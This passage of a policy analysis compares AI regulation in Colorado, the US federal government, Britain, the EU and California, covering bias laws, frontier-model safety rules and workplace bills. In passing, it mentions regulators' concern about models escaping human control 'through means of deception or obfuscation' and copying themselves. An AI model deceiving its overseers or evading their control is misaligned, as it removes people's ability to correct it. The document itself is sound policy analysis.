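Democrats as much as Republicans had concerns about the law from the start. KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) recounts that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it and almost immediately promised in a letter to change it, citing the technology industry's concerns. Two other Democrats also signed the letter: Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, and Robert Rodriguez, its Senate sponsor. Businesses and consumer advocates failed to agree on a revision in the 2025 session and again in a special session that August, so the legislature could only postpone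 the start date from February to the end of June 2026.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's law. A December 2025 executive order had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and on April 24 the department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the case continued.

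The law's text gave some support to an equal-protection claim. Its definition of discrimination included unintended differences in results between groups, so a company might have to consider race to avoid them. It also exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A critic could say that this exemption treats people differently by race. A defender could answer that the law covered only "unlawful" differences, and that federal employment law has long covered unintended ones. The legislature passed a replacement about two weeks after the court's order, so this argument never got a full hearing.

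This suggests that bias rules can draw opposition that roll calls don't capture. In Colorado, the anti-discrimination provisions helped bring in the Justice Department, a powerful opponent with no vote in the legislature. A law that only required companies to notify people about AI would give the department far less basis for a claim about race.

### The two laws compared

Polis had formed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders, and the group's framework became the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The bill passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, in less than two weeks and with few changes. Republican senators Barbara Kirkmeyer and Mark Baisley were among its sponsors. Polis signed it on May 14, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

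| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care | Nothing beyond existing discrimination law |
| Risk management program | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after significant changes | None |
| Reporting discrimination a company discovers | To the attorney general within 90 days | None |
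| Developers' information for deployers | Uses, limits, training data and steps taken against discrimination | Uses, limits, types of training data and instructions for human review |
| Notice | Before a decision, plus a public statement of systems in use | Before a decision, and a prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Main reasons and the AI's part in them | What the decision was and the AI's part in it, within 30 days |
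| Correction and appeal | Correct wrong data; human review if technically feasible | Correct wrong data; human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new law drops the duties to prevent discrimination in advance but keeps most of the duties to inform people in some form. Chaney's Idaho bill changed in much the same way in 2019. KUNC's article on the law mentions notice and appeal but omits the explanation that companies owe people after an unfavorable decision. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) lists impact assessments and risk management programs among the duties, but the signed text contains neither.

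The new law also adds rules on who pays when AI discriminates. If a decision breaks the state's existing discrimination laws, a court divides the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised. The law voids contract terms that would make one company cover the cost of another's discriminatory acts (Holland & Knight, 2026). For example, a software company can't use a contract to make an employer pay for the software company's own part in a biased hiring tool.

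Most of the law doesn't apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to health providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy rules, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers count as compliant if they follow the state's 2021 insurance law. That law, the bias law that divided the parties most sharply in 2021, is still in force, and its testing duties are now stricter than those for employers and banks.

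In early December 2026, SB 26-189 had not taken effect. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt rules on explanations and appeals by then. Mills reports that the attorney general's office published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for October 26. Mills thought xAI's lawsuit could still disrupt the January start, although it challenged the 2024 law.

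### Did bias framing cost Republican votes?

Colorado's legislature passed a bias law in 2024 with few Republican votes. In May 2026, nearly every legislator voted for SB 26-189, which removed most of that law's anti-discrimination duties. This pattern appears to fit the prediction well, but the 2026 vote is weak evidence of how much either party liked the bill, because rejecting it would have left the 2024 law on the books, and that law could have taken effect in June. A Republican who would rather have had no AI law still had reason to vote for the 2026 bill if she disliked the 2024 law more. Democrats who preferred the stricter law also had reason to settle, since a court had blocked it and the governor wanted to change it.

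Democrats controlled both chambers throughout and could have kept the 2024 law without Republican votes. A Democratic governor, responding to the technology industry, began the effort to weaken it long before the federal government was involved. Business opposition, with the governor's backing, therefore explains the decision to rewrite the law better than partisanship does.

The lawsuit came too late to explain that decision, but it may have affected the bill's timing and content. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, said it had taken six months to get to the bill, which suggests that work on it was well under way before xAI sued. Still, two earlier rounds of negotiation had failed, and this one succeeded within weeks of the court order, close to the June deadline. A company that found this bill acceptable had less reason to hold out for an even weaker one, and consumer groups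 could no longer count on the old law taking effect. The deadline alone can't explain the agreement, since the legislature could have postponed the old law again without rewriting it, as it did in August 2025.

SB 26-189 is also some evidence that Republicans don't reject every bill that mentions discrimination. It refers repeatedly to the state's Anti-Discrimination Act and confirms that AI developers can be liable under it. Republicans voted for the bill in large numbers, though perhaps mainly to get rid of the 2024 law.

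Together, the state cases support a modest version of the claim. Illinois senators became more divided when a light reporting duty focused on race, which agrees with survey experiments in which racial arguments lowered Republican support for other policies. In Idaho and in Colorado's insurance fight, the bias provision came with a possible ban or a heavy testing duty, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. A better test would be to present the same legislators with a strict business rule unrelated to discrimination. If Republicans opposed it just as strongly, their objection would be mainly to the duty rather than the subject.

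### Two verdicts on the rewrite

Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, said of the new one that "everybody lost and everybody won". He wanted more consumer protection, but he stressed that Colorado was still the only state with such a law. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), his co-sponsor, Senate President James Coleman, said that it protects consumers and is reasonable for businesses to comply with. The Colorado Technology Association and an alliance of labor and consumer groups also welcomed it. The alliance's spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, called it a "good first step" and singled out the new path to holding developers accountable. On this view, the rewrite saved protections that a court or another delay might have eliminated.

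Mabrey voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but said it did "nowhere near enough". He wants individuals to be able to sue under the law, which neither version allows, and has promised to make the legislature debate it again.

The strongest reason for his view is that bias is hard to see in a single decision. A woman rejected by a hiring program may receive an accurate explanation, correct an error in her file and have a person reconsider her application, and still not learn that the program rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. Somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to find that out, and the 2024 law's impact assessments were meant to make companies look for such patterns. The new law doesn't require companies to check, though they remain liable if someone else proves discrimination.

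The effect of the remaining duties will depend on enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year how many cases the office has brought and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation first.

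## Safety and fairness in the same government programme

Most of the state laws dealt with bias, not catastrophic risk. National governments have more often covered both in one programme, sometimes along with jobs, and officials have later had to decide which parts to keep. The United States, Britain and the European Union (EU) all faced this choice in 2025. In each place, work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control survived or came back, while work on discrimination ended or became less obligatory. The three cases differ in timing and party politics, which helps in judging why this happened.

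### What Biden's order covered

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Its first paragraph lists discrimination, displaced workers and threats to national security as dangers of irresponsible AI use, and the order gives separate instructions on each (White House, 2023).

| Concern | Main instruction | Who had to act |
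|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Companies building the most powerful models |
| | Assess whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Civil rights | Coordinate enforcement of discrimination law, and report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing | Attorney general |
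| | Publish guidance on hiring software for federal contractors | Department of Labor |
| | Publish guidance on software that screens tenants | Housing department |
| Workers | Report on AI's effects on the labor market | Council of Economic Advisers |
| | Report on support for displaced workers, and publish best practices for employers | Department of Labor |

Only the measure in the first row put a new duty directly on AI companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Until officials settled on a better test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds,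 or about eleven and a half days.

The order came closest to addressing existential risk in its definition of a dangerous model, which covered models that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself.

Under the civil rights instructions, agencies mostly had to apply existing laws. Biden could only "encourage" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias. The labor instructions were even weaker. The Department of Labor would write best practices, and other agencies would then consider encouraging people to follow them.

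Safety and fairness overlapped in the definition of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. These flaws included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as dangerous behavior. Otherwise the safety and fairness parts hardly depended on each other, so a later president could have cancelled the civil rights instructions and kept the reporting duty.

### Why Republicans wanted to repeal it

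Trump began promising to cancel the order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). The promise then went into the Republican platform, which party officials approved on July 8, 2024 and convention delegates adopted a week later (Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). The platform called the order dangerous, saying it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

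It did not specify the ideas. The civil rights section is the obvious candidate, since it promised to advance "equity" and cited Biden's earlier order on racial equity. But several prominent critics had complaints unrelated to fairness. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, said in TIME that the order burdened small businesses and could end America's lead over China. The investor Ben Horowitz attacked the regulation of "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the computing thresholds in the safety section. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer argued that Biden had politicized AI by acting alone through an order of about 110 pages instead of working with Congress.

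Demand from Republican voters does not seem to have prompted the pledge. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, also reported by TIME, 75 percent of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be first.

Republican senators were divided over a bill to write the U.S. AI Safety Institute into law, which the Senate Commerce Committee considered on July 31, 2024. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested advanced models and wrote voluntary guidelines. MeriTalk lists three Democrats, three Republicans and one independent as sponsors, and Transformer reports that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opposed it. He complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI treated "historical, societal and systemic biases" as an extraordinary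 risk, and that the bill would make permanent a "radical" institute run by White House officials and big technology companies.

The committee accepted an amendment from Cruz to restrict federal guidance on fairness. According to MeriTalk, it would have kept federal agencies from advising that one race or sex is inherently superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer reports that it would also have barred them from saying AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the committee then approved the amended bill by voice vote. The bill never became law.

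It is unclear whether the amendment removing fairness made the safety bill acceptable to Republicans. Republican Senator Todd Young of Indiana had written the bill with the committee's Democratic chair before anyone added the amendment, so he hadn't needed it. The amendment would not have resolved Cruz's objection to the institute itself. A voice vote leaves no record of whether anyone changed sides.

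### Repeal and the new meaning of bias

Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). Three days later, a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Government Technology noted that it did not make clear what this phrase meant. Experts had told the publication that they expected the new administration to pay less attention to discrimination and more to the workforce and cybersecurity.

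The administration didn't want to talk about safety at first either. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later said that Vice President Vance had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement described the center as "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

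Observers of the institute disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. CAISI's list of subjects supports MacKenzie's view. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and Biden's order had covered all three. But Carvao has a point about less certain dangers, because loss of control is harder to call "demonstrable" than a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon.

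Federal policy addressed bias again that July, but with a different meaning. Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first (Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). AfroTech reports that the administration calls these requirements "Unbiased AI Principles". The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a leading source of distortion in AI, and counts the concepts of systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of DEI. Biden's officials had worried about a program that turns down qualified Black applicants, while Trump's worried about a chatbot that draws historical figures as the wrong race to make a picture more diverse.

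A company could satisfy both demands, since one concerns decisions about people and the other concerns what a model tells them. But conservatives as well as progressives were now accusing AI companies of "bias." The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, kept only parts of Biden's program. It directed NIST to remove references to DEI from its framework for managing AI risks, but also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It kept a version of the labor provisions in Biden's order, which Republicans had seldom attacked, by asking the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on employment and help retrain displaced workers.

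### Safety returns without fairness

In 2026 the federal government became much more involved in AI safety testing. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from pursuing rapid innovation without guardrails. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traced the change to new models that were extremely good at finding security flaws in software, starting with Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

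On June 2, Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had discovered too late that it needed to "redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien). In August, the White House met leading AI companies and produced a voluntary framework for these reviews but did not publish it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

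Warner was right about the safety provisions, but nobody redid the civil rights provisions. The safety provisions also changed in one large way, as Biden had required companies to report their test results and Trump only asked them to volunteer.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The name suggests a treaty on machines far cleverer than people, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord has four layers of control:

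1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved.

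*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes most of the accord, and the quoted passages do not mention discrimination or jobs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises all four layers of the accord and does not mention either topic. The accord's list of areas to monitor is open-ended, so a company could add bias to it but is not required to. An auditor who followed the accord closely could therefore approve a model that consistently gave women worse career advice.

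On December 3, the companies and the White House task force on AI agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

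Supporters and critics of stronger regulation both found something to like in the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

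| Part of Biden's 2023 order | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies must report safety tests | Companies volunteer for government tests and agree to hire auditors |
| Agencies assess weapons and cyber risks | CAISI does much of this work |
| Agencies issue guidance against discrimination by AI | Nothing similar in the accord; agencies must buy "neutral" language models |
| Agencies study job losses and support for workers | In the 2025 action plan, but not in the accord |

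### Britain's change of name

Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute concentrated on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but it also studied AI's effects on society, and its early work included testing language models for bias.

On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it would run with the Home Office.

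Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. That was close to true for the technical staff, since bias had never been their main subject. The institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies AI and society, was alarmed that the government had ruled out attention to bias. Officials can quietly expand a small programme, but this is harder to do once they have publicly disowned it.

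The phrase "bias or freedom of speech" is an odd description of the institute's work, because the institute had never policed speech. It seems more likely to have been meant to reassure people who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship. Lutnick expressed that suspicion about American policy four months later, when he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. If the phrase was meant as reassurance, British ministers thought that being associated with fairness could harm the institute, at least in Washington. The phrase does not show that they were right, and the institute had not lost any support in Parliament over bias.

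Party politics explains less here than in the United States, because the ministers who dropped bias belonged to the center-left Labour Party, which had been in office for seven months. Discrimination by AI remained illegal in Britain under the Equality Act, so the change affected only who would study it.

### Four versions of the EU code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice explains how they can comply. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the law.

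The four published versions gave discrimination a different place.

| Version | Risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The same four | On a second list, of risks companies might consider |
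| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | An example of the wider risks companies must consider |

The third draft angered members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. They wrote to the Commission that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary narrowed a text legislators had already agreed on. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar objection.

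Both sides could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and large enough to affect the European market through its reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those who wanted a short list could stress the first requirement, because a crude hiring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, whereas only a very capable model is likely to help someone design a weapon. Their critics could point out that the second requirement names fundamental rights. A frontier model that a thousand employers use to screen applicants could also spread one bias much further than any single employer could.

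The critics got part of what they wanted in the final code. The drafters did not restore discrimination to the main list, but companies must now follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and fundamental rights are one of five categories they must consider. The examples include discrimination, privacy, economic security and "non-human welfare", which presumably refers to animals but doesn't exclude AI systems. Companies still have more freedom over these risks than over the main four, because a company can conclude that its model doesn't pose them at a systemic level.

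The EU's AI Act still addresses discrimination, mainly through separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules make the narrower code easier to defend, but only if they work. They also apply mostly to particular uses rather than to the underlying general-purpose model.

### Which explanation fits?

The American case offers some support for the idea that fairness made safety a target. The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas covered the entire order, and the safety reporting duty was repealed with the rest. But Horowitz and other industry critics disliked the duty itself, and Vance was trying to end talk of safety. Republicans would probably have repealed a Biden order that dealt only with safety, though the fairness provisions may have given them a better slogan.

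Safety did not push fairness out of American policy either. Trump cancelled the civil rights instructions in January 2025, more than a year before the White House turned back to safety. In April 2025 he also told agencies in every field, not just AI, to stop enforcing civil rights law against practices that have unequal effects without intentional discrimination. That policy would have ended much of the federal work on biased software even if nobody had worried about extinction. The simplest explanation is therefore that Trump's election led the government to drop fairness, and the cyber-capable models of 2026 led it to return to safety.

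Europe comes closer to a case of one concern displacing another, because the drafters of its code compared the risks directly and decided which ones every company had to address. But the final code made companies consider fundamental rights more seriously than the third draft did, and it kept all four main risks. This suggests that attention to weapons was not crowding out attention to rights, since the drafters did not have to weaken one to strengthen the other.

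Industry pressure could help explain the pattern in all three places. The leading companies already tested for weapons and cyberattack risks, and most had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety test information with governments, according to TIME. A rule or pledge on such testing therefore required relatively little new work from them. Fairness duties are less predictable, since a company's general-purpose model can affect millions of decisions by customers the company doesn't control. In Europe, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the largest developers had better access to the code's drafters than civil society did. Better access wouldn't prove influence, however, and industry also disliked parts of the safety chapter.

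The EU code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and companies could choose which to sign. Meta refused to sign any of them, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. Because the chapters were separate, a company that objected strongly to the copyright rules could still accept the safety rules. Biden's order had separate sections too, but a president who wanted to be seen cancelling it had little reason to review them one by one.

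The White House accord needed signatures from six companies but no votes in Congress, so the administration didn't have to offer civil rights groups or unions anything. The text leaves open whether the commitments will later become law. A bill to do that would need 60 votes in the Senate, and those groups' allies there could ask for something in return for their votes.

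## California: separate bills for catastrophe, bias and work

California's legislature wrote separate bills for each concern, whereas Biden's order and the EU code each covered several at once. Between 2024 and 2026 it considered two bills on catastrophic risk, two on discrimination and two on software that manages workers. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the first catastrophic-risk bill and the first workplace bill, then signed a narrower version of each about a year later. The legislature did not send him either discrimination bill.

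The state constitution limits a bill to one subject, but courts read that rule loosely, so sponsors could probably have combined at least some of these measures. Unlike sponsors in Congress, they did not need Republican votes, because Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. They did need the governor, because the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years, and they needed the Democrats who listened to business. California therefore offers little evidence on whether a bias rule loses Republican votes, but it is more useful for comparing how the same people treated different concerns.

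### The safety bill of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon built with AI's help or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required companies to test their safety (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers.

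People disagree about how heavy these duties were. The blogger thezvi argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly required companies to have a safety policy, say what it was and follow it. But companies also had to worry about the liability and the shutdown duty, which went further.

SB 1047 had support from groups with different concerns, but it did not combine those concerns in one bill. Three groups sponsored it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund works on catastrophic risk. Encode Justice began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, so its first cause was AI bias. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, also supported the bill, and more than 100 people in film and television urged Newsom to sign it, although nothing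 in it stopped studios from replacing actors. SAG-AFTRA had separate bills on digital copies of performers, which Newsom signed that same month.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. After winning some changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The California Chamber of Commerce thought it would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the center of the industry (CalChamber (2024)).

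Some critics made a version of the distraction argument. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. She also worried about the bill's effect on innovation, so it is hard to know whether rules on discrimination would have won her over or given her more to object to.

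The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, a website about the state's AI policy. The single no vote is weaker evidence of broad support than it looks, because seven senators didn't vote and Democrats held 32 seats. The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 on August 28, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call, so press counts often differ from the official ones.

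### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He had three main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks.
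- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

The first two objections would require the bill to cover more developers but exempt many ordinary uses. Wiener complained in a post quoted by TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* that the governor's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

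Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with bills on "current, rapidly evolving risks", which he said included disruptions in the workforce. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. So the state still legislated on more immediate problems that year, despite the argument over catastrophe.

### What changed in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a panel of experts to advise on AI risks. One of its leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a short measure to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. He added rules for frontier developers that July, after the panel reported. The final law adopts key elements of the panel's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

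| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models, with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and give it to the attorney general | Publish it and follow it |
| New models | Test for the ability to cause critical harm | Publish a report that summarizes risk assessments |
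| Shutdown | Be able to turn off models under the developer's control | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, sooner if lives are at risk |
| Penalty | Liability for harm or an imminent threat | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Wiener moved the furthest, giving up the audits, the shutdown duty and the liability for harm but keeping the parts that let the public see what companies had promised. Anthropic went from lukewarm approval to formal endorsement. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. Much of the industry stayed opposed, and Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of its largest companies spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against SB 53. Newsom signed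 it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto of the earlier bill. His office said the law would build public trust while encouraging innovation (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025)).

SB 53 meets only one of the three objections in Newsom's veto message for SB 1047. It has a better claim to rest on expert evidence, since his own panel helped shape it. But it still applies only to the largest models, and its rules depend no more on where a model is used than SB 1047's did. If Newsom had meant those two objections as conditions, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. It seems more likely that he signed it because its duties were lighter and the panel backed it.

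### Two attempts at a discrimination law

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the Assembly, was already working on the kind of bill Newsom seemed to invite with his second objection. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required developers of AI systems used in critical decisions, and the businesses using those systems, to assess them for discrimination. In late August, amendments narrowed the bill to employment decisions, and Bauer-Kahan let it die without a final vote.

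She tried again with AB 1018 in 2025. Its sponsors were the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 that June (Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025)). Democrats held 60 Assembly seats, so at least ten of them did not vote yes. All four senators who opposed it in committee were Republicans.

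The bill covered decisions by businesses and government agencies about apartment leases, school admissions, hiring, promotion and firing. CalMatters (2025) reported that in September 2025 Bauer-Kahan postponed it until 2026 to allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. In the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Samantha Gordon of TechEquity called the bill's protections simple: companies would test their tools for bias and tell people when AI played a part in a critical decision.

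By the end of August 2026, only the second half of that description was still true. The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1018* show that amendments removed people's right to opt out, the outside audits and finally the developers' impact assessments. The remaining bill was much like Colorado's rewritten law. Developers would supply instructions, and people who received an unfavorable decision would get an explanation and a chance to appeal.

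The changes did not satisfy the opponents. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a statement from a business group, called them "meaningful improvements" but objected that the bill still created a new set of state rules and a new risk of lawsuits. Hospitals still opposed the bill through a coalition, even though they had won an exemption related to federal health privacy law. AB 1018 then missed the deadline for a Senate vote and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The full Senate never voted on either bill, so the record does not show which members were unwilling to support them.

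### "No Robo Bosses"

The workplace bills were mainly about how employers use software to manage people, rather than job loss. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 of 2025, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It would also have barred them from using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion (Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025)). The ban on inferring religion was a protection against discrimination inside a labor bill. HR Dive reports that employers would also have had to tell workers in advance that they used automated systems.

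Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He shared McNerney's concerns but thought the rules too broad, and objected especially to notice requirements that would have covered harmless tools. Business groups had made opposing the bill a priority. Of the 29 bills CalChamber labeled "Cost Drivers", SB 7 was the only one to pass with what it considered the worst provisions intact (CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025)).

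McNerney's second version, SB 947, kept the central rule. An employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker must have a person corroborate the result. The employer must also notify the worker when giving the decision and, on request, describe the data behind it. No other state bans relying solely on such a system for these decisions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026)). The Senate gave final approval on August 31, 2026 by 29 to 10 (LegiScan's *CA SB947*), close to its elected split of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. Newsom signed the bill on September 30. Employers must comply from July 1, 2027 (CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026)).

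Other laws from the same session address job loss more directly. SB 951 gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a study of AI's effect on hiring. SB 928 prohibits replacing California State University faculty with AI (California Federation of Labor Unions (2026)).

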